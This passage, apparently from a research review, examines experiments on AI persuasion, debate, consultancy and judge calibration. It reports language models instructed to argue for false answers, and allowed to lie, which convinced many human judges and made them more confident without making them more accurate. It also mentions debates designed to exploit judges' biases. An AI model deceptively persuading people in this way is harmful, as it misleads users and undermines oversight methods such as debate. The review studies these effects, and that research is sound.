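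This close match results partly from the scoring. A judge who goes from a wrong answer with 60% confidence to a right one with 70% moves 130 points on the unhalved scale, while one who becomes 10 points surer of the same answer moves only 10. Many judges shifted a little without switching answers, but the switches affect the average far more.

### Puzzles and track records

Jones and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether people learn how far to trust an adviser, but they also tested whether truth persuades better than falsehood. Judges first answered 30 two-option puzzles alone and rated their confidence in each answer. The judges then discussed five of the puzzles with a persuader and answered each one again afterwards.

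The first four conversations gave the persuader a track record. Helpful persuaders always argued for the right answer, unhelpful ones always for the wrong answer, and mixed ones for each half the time. Every persuader agreed with the judge's first answer in two of these conversations and disagreed in the other two. In the fifth conversation, it always disagreed. Model persuaders were allowed to lie and were told never to change sides.

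| Experiment | Judges | Persuader | Did judges learn the right answer after each conversation? | Last question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 students | GPT-4.5 | Yes | One the judge was unsure about |
| 2 | 128 students | GPT-4.5 | No | One the judge was unsure about |
| 3 | 420 students | GPT-4.5 or a one-line hint | About half did | The one the judge was most confidently right about |
| 4 | 263 online participants | GPT-5 or another participant | Yes | One the judge was confident about |

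In Experiments 1, 2 and 4, a random draw determined whether the last persuader argued for a true or a false answer. In Experiment 3, the last persuader always argued for a false answer, so that last conversation can't show a truth advantage.

Jones and colleagues scored each conversation by persuasion success and by confidence change. Confidence change, their version of belief shift, is half the judge's movement on the scale from −100 to +100.

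Since the last persuader always disagreed, a judge who just guessed again could count as persuaded. To allow for this, Jones and colleagues compared the success rate with the chance of switching without persuasion, (1 − c) / 2, where c is the judge's starting confidence. This chance averaged 40% in Experiment 1, where persuaders succeeded 79% of the time. It averaged only about 2.8% in Experiment 3, where judges were 95% confident on average.

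This formula assumes that people's confidence is accurate. The students who tried out the puzzles were considerably overconfident, so judges who claim to be 95% sure may well switch more than 2.8% of the time when asked again. Comparing true and false answers is safer, because chance switching adds about the same amount to both success rates if the judges are equally confident.

Chance switching also inflates the measured change in confidence. If a judge is 21% confident in one answer, then switches at random and is 21% confident in the other, that counts as a 21-point move toward the persuader. If 40% of judges did this, the average change would be about 8 points without any persuasion. Jones and colleagues don't describe a matching correction for confidence, so their 33-point average in Experiment 1 may be partly due to chance switching.

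### True answers against false ones

The table gives the success rates for the main comparisons between true and false answers. All use conversations in which the persuader disagreed with the judge and the judge could not tell from the persuader's track record whether its current answer was true. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if truth made no difference. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05.

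| Conversations | Persuader | True answer | False answer | p | Preregistered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last, Experiment 1 | GPT-4.5 | 76% | 82% | 0.46 | Yes |
| Last, Experiment 4 | People | 65% | 33% | 0.001 | Yes |
| Last, Experiment 4 | GPT-5 | 78% | 63% | 0.06 | Yes |
| First, all experiments | Models | 82% | 60% | 0.002 | No |
| Last, Experiments 1, 2 and 4 | Models | 81% | 78% | 0.33 | No |
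| First and last combined | Models | 81% | 71% | 0.01 | No |

Researchers commit to a preregistered test before analysing the data, so they cannot pick the most favourable comparison afterwards. Jones and colleagues also preregistered a test that combined people and GPT-5 in Experiment 4, and it showed a clear truth advantage (p = 0.002).

In Experiment 4, truth's advantage was 32 points for people and 15 for GPT-5, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.27). With only 140 conversations, GPT-5's advantage could plausibly be anywhere from nothing to about 30 points, so the experiment does not show that truth helps people but not models.

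The contrast between Experiments 1 and 4 is harder to dismiss, and Jones and colleagues attribute it to confidence. Judges were 21% confident about the last question in Experiment 1, compared with 90% in Experiment 4. But Experiment 4 also had a different model, older judges and fewer questions. The first conversations in Experiments 1 and 2 are a closer comparison, because the same students talked to the same model, GPT-4.5, about questions they were confident about. The model succeeded 84% of the time with true answers and 57% with false ones.

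The combined conversations with models are also the source of the estimates in the previous section, a truth advantage of about 1 point at 50% starting confidence and 17 points at 90%. The underlying success rates show where this difference comes from:

| Judge's starting confidence | Judge starts wrong, model argues for the truth | Judge starts right, model argues for a falsehood |
|---|---|---|
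| 50% | 83% | 82% |
| 90% | 77% | 60% |

The truth advantage grows because confident people with the right answer resist being talked out of it, not because true answers become more persuasive. Confidence alone is not enough to protect people from persuasion, since people who were confidently wrong were persuaded almost as readily as people who were unsure and wrong. Perhaps those with the right answer more often had reasons for it that held up under discussion.

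This analysis was exploratory, so the exact figures need confirming in a new experiment. The conditions for a large advantage were also uncommon. Judges gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those were wrong.

Measured as confidence change, the truth advantage is about 5 points at 50% starting confidence and 14 at 90%, a much less steep increase than in the success rate advantage. The threshold between the two answers can explain the difference. At 50% confidence, over 80% of judges switched whichever side the model defended, so a slightly better argument could persuade few additional people to switch, but it could still make those who switched more certain.

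Truth had an advantage on most questions, but falsehood had the advantage on some, including whether the repeating decimal 0.999... equals 1. The two are equal, but persuaders found this counterintuitive truth harder to defend than the false claim.

### Do people need a conversation?

In Experiment 3, some judges saw only a message naming one answer as correct. Among judges who received no feedback, GPT-4.5 succeeded 81% of the time with true answers and 48% with false ones in the first four conversations. The messages alone succeeded 25% of the time when true and 32% when false. Jones and colleagues conclude that truth has an advantage only when people can discuss the answer.

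This makes sense, since a conversation can expose the flaws in a false argument. But one group had a persuader that was always right and the other had one that was always wrong, so the effect of truth could be mixed with the effect of growing trust or distrust. In the first conversation, before the persuader had a track record, the success rates were 65% and 59%, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap then grew over the next three conversations. In Experiment 2, the gap was large from the start and did not grow. The contrast between conversations and hints is striking, but an experiment that randomly varied truth within each format would provide much better evidence.

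### More confidence, no more accuracy

In Experiment 1, most judges changed their answer to the last question and felt much surer of the new one. Their confidence rose from 21% to 76%, but their accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

Judges who started out wrong became right 76% of the time, while those who started out right stayed right only 18% of the time, which gives an average accuracy of 47%. Accuracy hardly changed even though four in five judges switched, because the model was equally likely to be correcting or misleading them.

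Experiment 4 produced nearly the reverse, with judges' confidence falling from 90% to 78% and their accuracy rising from 50% to 61%. The rise in accuracy is about half the truth advantage for people and GPT-5 combined, as expected when persuaders defend true and false answers equally often. Using rising confidence as a sign that the conversations helped would favor Experiment 1 over Experiment 4.

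### When only one outcome is significant

Jones and colleagues report matching tests of success and confidence change for 28 comparisons, most of them about track records. The two estimates point in the same direction in all 28. Both are significant in 13 comparisons, neither is significant in 11, and only confidence change is significant in the other four.

The agreement on direction is less impressive than it looks, because judges' answers largely determine their confidence scores. If people who switched and people who stayed ended up equally confident, we could calculate the average confidence change without looking at any individual ratings:

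confidence change = ½ × [confidence before + confidence after × (2 × success rate − 1)]

For Experiment 1, this gives ½ × [21 + 76 × 0.58], or about 33 points, which is what Jones and colleagues report. For the last conversations in Experiments 3 and 4, it gives about 31 and 53 points, compared with the reported 29 and 54. The individual ratings therefore added little to the averages. The two outcomes could have differed more if people had ended up less sure of their answers.

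These are the four comparisons in which only confidence change was significant:

| Comparison | p for confidence change | p for success |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: helpful persuaders against mixed ones | 0.026 | 0.086 |
| Experiment 1: truth advantage of mixed persuaders against unhelpful ones | 0.023 | 0.053 |
| Experiment 1: truth advantage of helpful persuaders against unhelpful ones | 0.042 | 0.576 |
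| Experiment 3: effect of track record in conversations against hints, with feedback | 0.049 | 0.566 |

The yes-or-no outcome's lower statistical power is probably enough to explain the first two rows. A judge who barely prefers the new answer counts the same as one who is certain of it. If final beliefs followed a bell curve, an experiment that counted only switches would need about 1.6 times as many people to detect the same effect when half the judges switch, and nearly three times as many when 90% do. The loss of power was probably smaller here because most judges ended up confident in one answer or the other.

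The third row has the same problem, but more extreme. Helpful persuaders succeeded in 38 of 40 conversations (95%). With only two failures, no test could show much about whether true or false answers did better, but judges' confidence could still vary among the 38 successes.

The disagreement in the fourth row has a different cause. It seems to arise mainly because Jones and colleagues analysed the outcomes on different scales, success in log-odds and confidence in points. With feedback, a helpful track record raised success from 21% to 67% in conversations and from 6% to 25% with hints. In points, the gains are 46 and 19, so the track record seems to have mattered more in conversations, but in log-odds they are about 2.0 and 1.7. A rough calculation from the group sizes suggests that the difference between the success gains would also have been significant in points.

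In one exploratory result, only success was significant. In the last conversation of Experiment 1, unhelpful persuaders still persuaded 61% of judges, significantly more than chance (p = 0.007), while the 19-point change in confidence was not quite significant (p = 0.086). None of these cases is good evidence that the two outcomes lead to opposite conclusions about truth.

### Persuaders who give up

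GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 sometimes conceded, abandoning the answer they had to defend. Together they did so in 4% of conversations, including 8% of those with false answers but only one of the 1,467 with true answers. A model that disagreed with the judge and didn't concede succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 8% when it conceded.

One puzzle accounts for nearly half of these concessions. In it, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, so the jar is half full on day 9. Models that had to defend the wrong answer, day 5, conceded 54% of the time. The reasoning is so short that any honest attempt to explain it leads to the right answer. Models never conceded on 11 of the 30 questions.

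Models conceded more often when the judge resisted. When defending a falsehood, they conceded in 11% of conversations with judges who disagreed with them at the start and in 2.6% with those who agreed. But about a fifth of concessions came in the model's first message, before the judge could apply much pressure. In 14 cases, the model corrected a judge who had agreed with its false answer.

GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations. Jones and colleagues had dropped the questions with the most concessions before testing it, but GPT-4.5 had still conceded on the remaining questions, in 4.6% of the conversations where it was assigned a false answer. Human persuaders conceded in 6.4% of their conversations. The researchers separately tracked other human persuaders who never argued for their assigned answer.

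Concessions increase the measured truth advantage without requiring judges to see through a false argument, so some of that advantage may not reflect people's judgment. The combined estimate uses 677 conversations with models, 12 of which included a concession. Excluding those 12 raises the success rate with false answers from 71% to 73%, reduces the truth advantage from 10 percentage points to 8, and raises the p-value from 0.011 to 0.053. Excluding four more conversations, in which the model never argued for its answer, makes almost no further difference.

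The estimate barely changes, though it is no longer significant by the usual standard. The truth advantage grows with the judge's confidence, and this pattern is slightly stronger after these exclusions, so concessions don't explain it. They also don't explain the advantage for human persuaders, which is 25 points with every conversation included and 27 without those who conceded or never tried. In Costello and colleagues' third study, persuaders who changed sides accounted for roughly half of the truth advantage.

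Jones and colleagues argue that excluding concessions gives a lower bound. Some models may have given up because the judge understood the question well enough to expose the mistake. Excluding those conversations removes some of the judges who were best at resisting falsehood, which makes false answers look more persuasive. The argument is less convincing for concessions in the first message. Including concessions is more useful for studying how models behave when told to mislead, while excluding them is more useful for studying how people respond to a persuader who sticks to a falsehood.

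### Arguing for what one believes

Even without concessions, models may argue better for true answers because they already lean toward them.

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) studied this leaning on questions with no correct answer. Most were moral dilemmas, such as whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a struggling student who needs to pass. They asked four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 300 questions, and kept the 145 on which every model took a consistent position even when the question was reworded. They treated that position as the model's belief, though they acknowledge that this is a fairly weak measure of belief. The models then debated one another, arguing both sides of each question, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker Anthropic model, chose the winner.

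All four models won more often when they defended the side they believed, and they also did better on that side in consultancies. But when GPT-5-chat compared individual arguments the same debater made for each side, it preferred the ones that went against the debater's belief. It rated them clearer and more relevant, and they tended to cite more evidence.

Carro and colleagues suggest that arguing against one's beliefs takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, as lying sometimes does in people, but they are unsure whether this applies to models. A simpler possible explanation is that one model chose the winners of whole debates and a different model rated the quality of single arguments. If Haiku had done both, the ratings might have matched the wins.

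The wins may partly reflect Haiku's own opinions. When both sides argued at once, its verdicts on a given question favoured the same side 84.5% of the time on average, whoever was arguing. If the models share many moral views, the side a debater believed was often the side Haiku already preferred. Carro and colleagues also think the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role. Their results make it plausible that believing a position helps a model argue for it persuasively, but don't show how much of the truth advantage in other experiments comes from the debater's belief.

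Human persuaders allow a more direct comparison, because Jones and colleagues knew how each one had answered the question beforehand. People were about equally successful in the last conversation when arguing for their own first answer (50%) and against it (48%). Truth mattered much more when they argued against it:

| Human persuader's position | True answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|
| Their own first answer | 56% | 43% |
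| The opposite of their first answer | 74% | 26% |

People did best when defending the truth on a question they had initially got wrong, perhaps because they had made the judge's mistake themselves and could explain why it was tempting. They did worst when defending a falsehood after getting the question right, which could mean that people find it hard to argue convincingly for something they think is false. In both cases they were arguing against their own answer, which suggests that belief was not what mattered most.

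This pattern is exploratory and comes from only 123 conversations, and the difference between the two truth advantages was just short of significance (p = 0.051). Question difficulty may also explain some of it, because persuaders were more likely to have been right about the easier puzzles, whose wrong answers may be hard for anyone to defend.

Even when they defended a true answer, people made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One person told the judge that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". If a judge accepts such an argument, it still counts as a success for the truth on both outcomes.

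## Confidence calibration

Judge accuracy counts a wrong answer the same whether the judge was 55% or 95% sure of it, even though a judge who is 55% sure may check the answer and one who is 95% sure probably won't. Confidence alone is no better guide to whether a conversation helped, since Jones and colleagues found in their first experiment that it could rise steeply while accuracy stayed flat. Researchers can learn more by comparing confidence with accuracy to see whether judges are right as often as they expect to be.

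Calibration is how closely judges' stated confidence matches their accuracy at each confidence level. When calibrated judges say they are 80% sure, they are right about 80% of the time. Judges are overconfident if they are right less often than their stated confidence implies, and underconfident if they are right more often.

Suppose there are two groups of 100 judges, and 70 judges in each group answer correctly. Everyone in the first group is 70% sure of their answer, and everyone in the second is 95% sure. The groups are equally accurate, but the first is calibrated and the second is overconfident by 25 percentage points.

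Calibration also differs from resolution, the ability to give higher confidence to correct answers than to wrong ones. Neither group above has any resolution, because all its members state the same confidence, so nobody could use it to find the 30 mistakes. Suppose instead that half of the judges say 90% and are right 90% of the time, while the other half say 50% and are right 50% of the time. Accuracy is still 70% and calibration is perfect, but a researcher can now see that the 50% answers need checking. If the same judges had said 100% and 80%, their confidence would have been 10 and 30 points too high, but it would have separated good answers from doubtful ones just as well. A researcher who knew this could correct the numbers afterwards, but no correction can add resolution to a group whose members all say 95%.

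### Two scores for stated beliefs

The Brier score measures the squared gap between a stated probability and what turned out to be true. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of how well language models judge their own answers, defines it as:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability that an answer is right, and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. Michael and colleagues instead used a logarithmic score, the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the judge assigned to the correct answer. On this score, higher is better, and the maximum is 0.

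| Probability given to the true answer | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.0025 | −0.07 |
| 70% | 0.09 | −0.51 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −1 |
| 30% | 0.49 | −1.74 |
| 5% | 0.90 | −4.32 |
| 0% | 1 | minus infinity |

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most at the bottom of the table. A Brier score can't get worse than 1, but a single judge who is certain of a wrong answer makes her whole group's average logarithmic score infinitely bad.

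Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a judge gets the best expected score by reporting exactly what she believes. For the Brier score, suppose she believes that an answer has probability q of being right, but reports r. Her expected score is:

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = q(1 − q) + (r − q)²

The judge can't change q(1 − q), which comes from her own uncertainty. The other term is zero if she reports her actual belief, q, and positive otherwise. If she believes an answer is 70% likely, her expected score is 0.21 for reporting 70%, 0.25 for reporting 50% and 0.30 for reporting 100%, where lower is better. With the logarithmic score, where higher is better, she can expect −0.88 for reporting 70%, −1 for 50% and −1.35 for 95%.

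Mean belief in the truth does not have this property. If a researcher paid the same judge a penny for every point of belief she placed on the true answer, she could expect 58 pence for reporting 70% and 70 pence for reporting 100%, so she would do best to report 100%. Mean belief shift is still a good summary of honest ratings, but researchers who want to pay judges for their ratings should use a proper score.

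### Direction, size and spread

Unlike judge accuracy, both scores respond to every change in belief. A judge whose belief in the truth rises from 49% to 51% improves her Brier score only from 0.26 to 0.24, while one whose belief rises from 51% to 99% improves hers from 0.24 to almost 0.

In both of the earlier ten-judge examples, the mean Brier score changed in line with mean belief in the truth rather than accuracy. In the first, accuracy rose but mean belief fell, and the Brier score worsened from 0.36 to 0.46. In the second, accuracy fell but mean belief rose, and the score improved from 0.20 to 0.16.

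It doesn't always. Suppose two judges start at 50%, and one rises to 100% while the other falls to 5%. Their mean belief in the truth rises by 2.5 points, yet their mean Brier score worsens from 0.25 to 0.45. One judge improved her score by 0.25 by becoming certain of the truth, and the other worsened hers by 0.65 by becoming nearly certain of a falsehood. The general relationship is:

mean Brier score = (1 − mean belief in the truth)² + variance of belief in the truth

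The variance measures how widely the judges' beliefs are spread around their average. A persuader who makes half the judges very sure of the truth and the other half very sure of a falsehood might look harmless by accuracy or mean belief, but the judges' Brier score would get worse.

A better Brier score doesn't necessarily mean better calibration, though, because it also depends on accuracy and resolution. Judges who are right 70% of the time and always say 70% score 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Miscalibration makes the score worse than that, while resolution makes it better. These are the scores for the four groups described above, all of them 70% accurate:

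| Stated confidence | Share right | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone says 70% | 70% | 0.21 |
| Everyone says 95% | 70% | 0.27 |
| Half say 90%, half say 50% | 90% and 50% | 0.17 |
| Half say 100%, half say 80% | 90% and 50% | 0.22 |

The judges in the bottom row are badly overconfident, but their resolution nearly offsets this, so they score almost as well as the judges who all say 70%.

### Calibration in debates and consultancies

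Michael and colleagues compared the formats with human persuaders. Nineteen people, most of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team, took turns debating and judging questions about stories from QuALITY. The judges hadn't read the stories and saw only the short quotations the debaters chose. They stated a probability for each answer on every turn and decided when to stop, losing 0.05 from their logarithmic score each time they continued. A chart showed them what they would score if either answer were right. Their pay didn't depend on their scores, but the researchers ranked them on a leaderboard.

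Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. With final answers grouped into 10-point bands of confidence, the average gap between confidence and accuracy (the expected calibration error) was 0.11 for debate and 0.17 for consultancy. Below 90% confidence, judges tended to be underconfident in debates and overconfident in consultancies. Above 90%, they were overconfident in both. Even in debates, judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time.

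Those confident mistakes lowered the consultancy judges' average logarithmic score to −1.24, of which at most about 0.2 was the penalty for extra rounds. Without that penalty, the average is still slightly worse than −1, the score for saying 50% every time, although the judges were right about three times in four. They could have scored about −0.83 by giving every answer they picked a 74% chance. Debate judges averaged −0.89 even with the penalty for extra rounds included. A few near-certain mistakes can have a large effect on a logarithmic average over 96 sessions, so the exact figure is less reliable than the accuracy.

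Khan and colleagues also found better Brier scores in debate than in consultancy, but their debate judges were underconfident overall. One possible reason is that the researchers had selected the 21 judges from a group of 30 for agreeing with one another and explaining their answers well. Another is that judges could state at most 95% confidence, so those who were certain and always right would look underconfident by 5 percentage points. Judges also varied much more in consultancies than in debates, mainly because some coped far better than others with a consultant defending a wrong answer.

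Debate also led to better Brier scores than consultancy in the COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues. The mean score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy. Debate's 10-point lead in accuracy explains about 0.03 of the final difference of 0.104, because judges who always stated their group's average accuracy would have scored 0.21 after debate and 0.24 after consultancy. The remaining 0.07 or so reflects how judges used the confidence scale. Consultancy lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points, so nearly all of the worsening in their Brier score came from misplaced confidence.

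Judges in both debates and consultancies were overconfident, especially when they were more than 80% sure. Among judges with mainstream views who started wrong and stayed wrong, confidence rose by 20.0 points in consultancies and 9.9 in debates.

Judges who started with the right answer were less likely to abandon it after hearing a consultant if they were confident. Of those who started less than 40% confident, 40.7% ended up wrong, compared with 26.7% of those who started at least 70% confident. In debates, where an opponent could object, the figures were 11.8% and 13.1%, so even unsure judges rarely abandoned a correct answer.

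### Confidence after hearing one side

Average confidence minus accuracy is a rough measure of overconfidence that doesn't require confidence bands. It can miss errors that cancel out, such as overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones. The table shows this measure for the human judges in Carro and colleagues' study and the quiz takers in Liu and colleagues' study. For quiz takers with a persuader, accuracy is averaged over cases where the persuader defended a right answer and cases where the persuader defended a wrong one, which were about equally common.

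| Judges | Accuracy | Average confidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, before debate | 41.3% | 58.2% | +16.9 |
| Carro and colleagues, after debate | 57.6% | 67.9% | +10.3 |
| Carro and colleagues, before consultancy | 51.3% | 57.4% | +6.2 |
| Carro and colleagues, after consultancy | 48.8% | 73.4% | +24.6 |
| Liu and colleagues, alone | 70.2% | 66.5% | −3.7 |
| Liu and colleagues, with a human persuader | 70.2% | 75.3% | +5.1 |
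| Liu and colleagues, with Claude | 68.8% | 78.9% | +10.1 |

People became more confident in every condition, but only the debate readers became more accurate. In the follow-up quiz, people were more confident with DeepSeek than alone (78.7% versus 68.8%) but less accurate (about 71% versus 75.3%). A fluent argument seems to make people more confident in their answers whether or not it makes those answers more accurate.

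In the quiz, confidence still predicted which answers were right, and Liu and colleagues found no sign that this relationship depended on whether the persuader was Claude or a person. Quiz takers could apparently tell their better answers from their worse ones, even though they overrated both.

Discussion among judges had an effect similar to that of consultancy. When some of the people who read a debate in Carro and colleagues' study discussed it with others, their confidence rose from 65.8% to 71.1%, but their accuracy didn't improve.

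Hearing both sides doesn't always help. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, had 192 people discuss hard questions with a version of GPT-4 that was right about 75% of the time. The participants knew that it was usually but not always right. Half of them first read arguments for both answers, which improved their accuracy on questions the model got wrong but gave them no advantage overall. Their final Brier score was 0.376, slightly worse than the 0.329 of people who had gone straight to the conversation. (Some versions of the Brier score run from 0 to 2, so these figures are best compared only with each other.)

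Unlike in a consultancy, the model in this experiment gave its own answer instead of an assigned one. People who simply trusted it would have been right three times in four, so arguments that made them doubt it could easily make their judgments less accurate. In a second study, people searched the internet to check the model's answers and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

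Language models that serve as judges also have calibration problems. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo was consistently overconfident. It sometimes reversed its choice merely because the two answers had swapped places, yet it remained over 98% confident, even though only one choice could be correct. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 began much better calibrated, with average confidence within a percentage point of its accuracy before it read a debate. The debate lowered its accuracy by about 6 points but its confidence by little more than 1, which left it overconfident by almost 6 points.

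### Using confidence to filter and combine answers

If confident answers are more often right, a researcher can keep those and check the rest. When Khan and colleagues dropped debate judgments with less than 75% confidence, they kept 65% of the questions, and accuracy on these was 94%. Overall accuracy was 88%, so judges must have been right about 77% of the time on the dropped questions, even though their confidence was below 75%, which is another sign of underconfidence.

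Carro and colleagues did the same with a pool of their debate readers. Accuracy was 61.3% overall, 74.0% among those who were at least 75% confident, and 75.0% among those who were at least 85% confident. Confidence had some resolution but was poorly calibrated, since even the most confident group was wrong a quarter of the time. Only 27.6% of the judgments met the 85% threshold, which is fewer than 90 people even if the pool included everyone who read a debate and was then asked about it. The 75.0% figure therefore has a margin of error of at least 9 points either way.

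*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports much less encouraging results, mostly from debates designed to exploit judges' biases. The most confident judges in these debates were right less than half the time.

Confidence can also serve as a weight when several judges vote. Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three judges who had read the same debate. They added up the confidence behind each answer within a group, so one judge with 90% confidence would outvote two with 40% each. The weighted votes were right for 45.8% of groups before the debate and 65.3% after it.

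Most of this gain came from the debate rather than the weighting. With a simple majority vote, the same groups went from 43.1% to 62.5%. After the debate, weighting added less than 3 points, raising the number of correct groups from 45 to 47. A difference of two groups is far too small to show that weighting works better in general.

Khan and colleagues had several judges answer each question, and confidence-weighted voting raised debate accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Simple majority voting also helped, but less. Weighted voting doesn't need calibrated judges, but it does need resolution, meaning that judges are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. If every judge stated twice the confidence she should, all the weights would double and the same answer would win.

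### When calibration figures mislead

Measured overconfidence, like belief shift, depends on how people read the confidence slider. Carro and colleagues labelled the ends of theirs "not at all confident" and "extremely confident", which doesn't settle whether 0 means a pure guess. Treating it as one, as Jones and colleagues do, makes everyone in the table above look more overconfident. On that reading, overconfidence in Carro and colleagues' experiments would fall from about 38 to 26 points with debate and rise from about 28 to 38 with consultancy. The contrast between the formats holds on either reading.

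A proper scoring rule doesn't solve this by itself, because it gives people a reason to report their beliefs carefully only if they know the rule and care about their score. Calculating Brier scores afterwards from an unpaid slider gives them no such reason. Michael and colleagues' leaderboard and chart came closer to providing one, although some judges may have cared little about their rank.

Calibration estimates also need many answers at each level of confidence. If perfectly calibrated judges give ten answers with 80% confidence, nearly a quarter of the time they will get either all ten right or no more than six, and so look clearly underconfident or overconfident. The expected calibration error averages the sizes of the gaps between confidence and accuracy and ignores their direction, so chance gaps in opposite directions don't cancel out. Even if judges were perfectly calibrated and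 spread their answers evenly between 50% and 100% confidence, the error would be about 0.06 for 154 debates and 0.07 for 96 consultancies. Chance could therefore account for a good part of Michael and colleagues' 0.11 for debate. The difference in sample size explains little of the gap between 0.11 and 0.17, though with so few sessions some of that gap could also be due to chance.

Brier scores are hard to compare across different kinds of question. *ConfidenceBench* uses four answers per question, so a model that guesses at random and reports 25% confidence scores 0.1875. A judge who guesses between two answers and reports 50% confidence scores 0.25, which looks worse even though both are only guessing.

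On balanced two-answer questions, a judge who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated but gives no indication of which answer is correct. Judges did something similar when Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 as the debater. These debates had the lowest calibration error of any format when the probabilities from every turn were counted, apparently because judges so often stayed between 50% and 60%. On average, the judges gained almost no information per round.

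## How long measured effects last

Almost all the effects described so far come from answers and ratings that people gave within minutes of the last argument. Someone who changes her mind in an experiment may change it back within a month. To find out whether the effects last, researchers ask the same people the same questions again later.

Retention is the share of the immediate effect that remains at the later survey, with both effects measured against a control group:

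retention = later effect / immediate effect

If persuaded people move 12 points further than the control group and are still 3 points ahead of it two months later, retention is 25%.

### Why the control group has to return too

*AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (Corbett and Tangen, 2025) studied 375 people who believed at least one of 16 misconceptions about psychology, such as the claim that we use only 10% of our brains. The study targeted the misconception each person believed most strongly. One group discussed it for three rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued against it. A second group read a textbook-style passage on the subject, and a third talked to Claude about healthcare, pets or firefighters. The table gives the average belief in the targeted misconception, from 0 to 100, among people who answered all four surveys.

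| Group | Before | Right after | 10 days later | 2 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI tutor | 91.2 | 52.3 | 50.3 | 57.1 |
| Textbook passage | 92.7 | 62.2 | 63.7 | 66.5 |
| Unrelated conversation | 89.1 | 85.4 | 77.7 | 75.4 |

In the tutor group, belief fell by 38.9 points at first and was still 34.1 points below its starting level after two months. Belief in the control group also fell, by 3.7 points at first and 13.7 points after two months. Subtracting the control group's changes leaves an effect of 35.1 points right after the conversation and 20.3 points two months later, so retention was about 58%, compared with 88% without the subtraction. Corbett and Tangen's estimates, which adjust for starting belief, imply retention of about 55%.

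The fall in the control group is probably regression to the mean, since the highest of each person's 16 ratings is often unusually high by chance. People who answer again in the same session can remember and repeat their earlier answers, but after two months they probably can't. Some may also have looked the claim up, or grown suspicious of a survey that kept asking about it. Whatever the cause, the tutor group would presumably have fallen too without tutoring.

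People who don't answer the follow-up are a harder problem, because their absence can bias measured retention. Suppose an argument moves everyone by 12 points, and a month later half of them have kept the whole change and half have kept none of it. True retention is 50%, but if 90% of the first half answer the follow-up and only 50% of the second half do, measured retention is 64%. Researchers often calculate both the immediate and the later effect from only the people who returned. This compares the same people at both times, but it doesn't remove the bias, because both halves had the same immediate effect.

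Corbett and Tangen found that people who dropped out had started with about the same belief as those who stayed. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show whether their beliefs were also similar at the end. By two months, the study had lost 20% of the control group, 11% of the tutor group and 8% of the textbook group. These uneven losses could bias the estimate in either direction.

### Fading beliefs and unchanged answers

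Suppose a judge's belief in the true answer rises from 45% to 60%. If she later loses half of that gain, her belief is 52.5% and she still picks the true answer. If she loses four fifths of it, her belief is 48% and she goes back to the false one. In general, a judge whose belief rises from p₀, below 0.5, to p₁, above 0.5, keeps her new answer as long as:

retention > (0.5 − p₀) / (p₁ − p₀)

Suppose a judge's confidence in an answer rises from 45% to 60%. She needs to retain a third of that gain to stay at 50%, the threshold for choosing that answer over the alternative. Another judge who moves from 36% to 51% has gained the same 15 points but needs to retain 93%. If both retain 40%, each is 6 points above where she started, so the measured belief shift fades equally in both. In a forced choice, however, the first judge keeps her new answer because she is at 51%, while the second, at 42%,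 returns to her old one.

Confident switches are much less likely to reverse as the effect fades. If a judge with the average confidence ratings from Jones and colleagues' first experiment switched to the true answer, her belief in it would have risen from 39.5% to 88%. She could lose almost four fifths of that gain and still favor the true answer.

Average retention also doesn't show how the fading is spread across people. If it is 50%, everyone may have lost half of their change, or half the people may have lost all of theirs. Nearly all of the new answers may remain in the first case, but half are lost in the second. A follow-up that records both answers and ratings could distinguish the two.

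### Follow-ups after one to ten months

In the first study of *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo talk with each participant for about eight minutes and argue against a conspiracy theory that the participant believed. Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group, about a fifth of its starting level. Of the 774 participants, 631 answered again after ten days and 529 after two months. Belief changed by an estimated 0.03 points between the end of the conversation and the two-month survey, with a margin of error of about 2.3 points.

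Retention was close to 100% if the control group's belief also stayed the same. The researchers report a direct comparison with the control group for other conspiracy theories that participants had believed at the start. Belief in these theories fell by about 6.1 points more in the treated group than in the control group right after the conversation, and by 5.3 points more two months later, so 88% of the effect remained, with a wide margin of error.

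The researchers also recalculated the effect as if everyone who failed to return had gone back to their original belief, and it was still 12.7 points. They describe this check as covering the 14% who didn't complete the follow-up, but about 32% were missing at two months. If that 32% had kept none of the effect and everyone else had kept all of it, the average would be 11.5 points, or 68% of the original effect.

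Right after the conversation, 27.4% of treated participants rated their theory below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. The average stayed stable over the next two months, so many of these treated participants were probably still below the midpoint at the end. But the average would not show whether some who had barely crossed the midpoint drifted back while others became more sceptical.

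Effects on political attitudes faded much faster. In their 2025 experiments on British politics, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again a month after they had talked to GPT-4o. Among people who answered both surveys, 36% of the effect remained for a first set of conversations about ten issues, and 42% for a second set that covered a much wider range.

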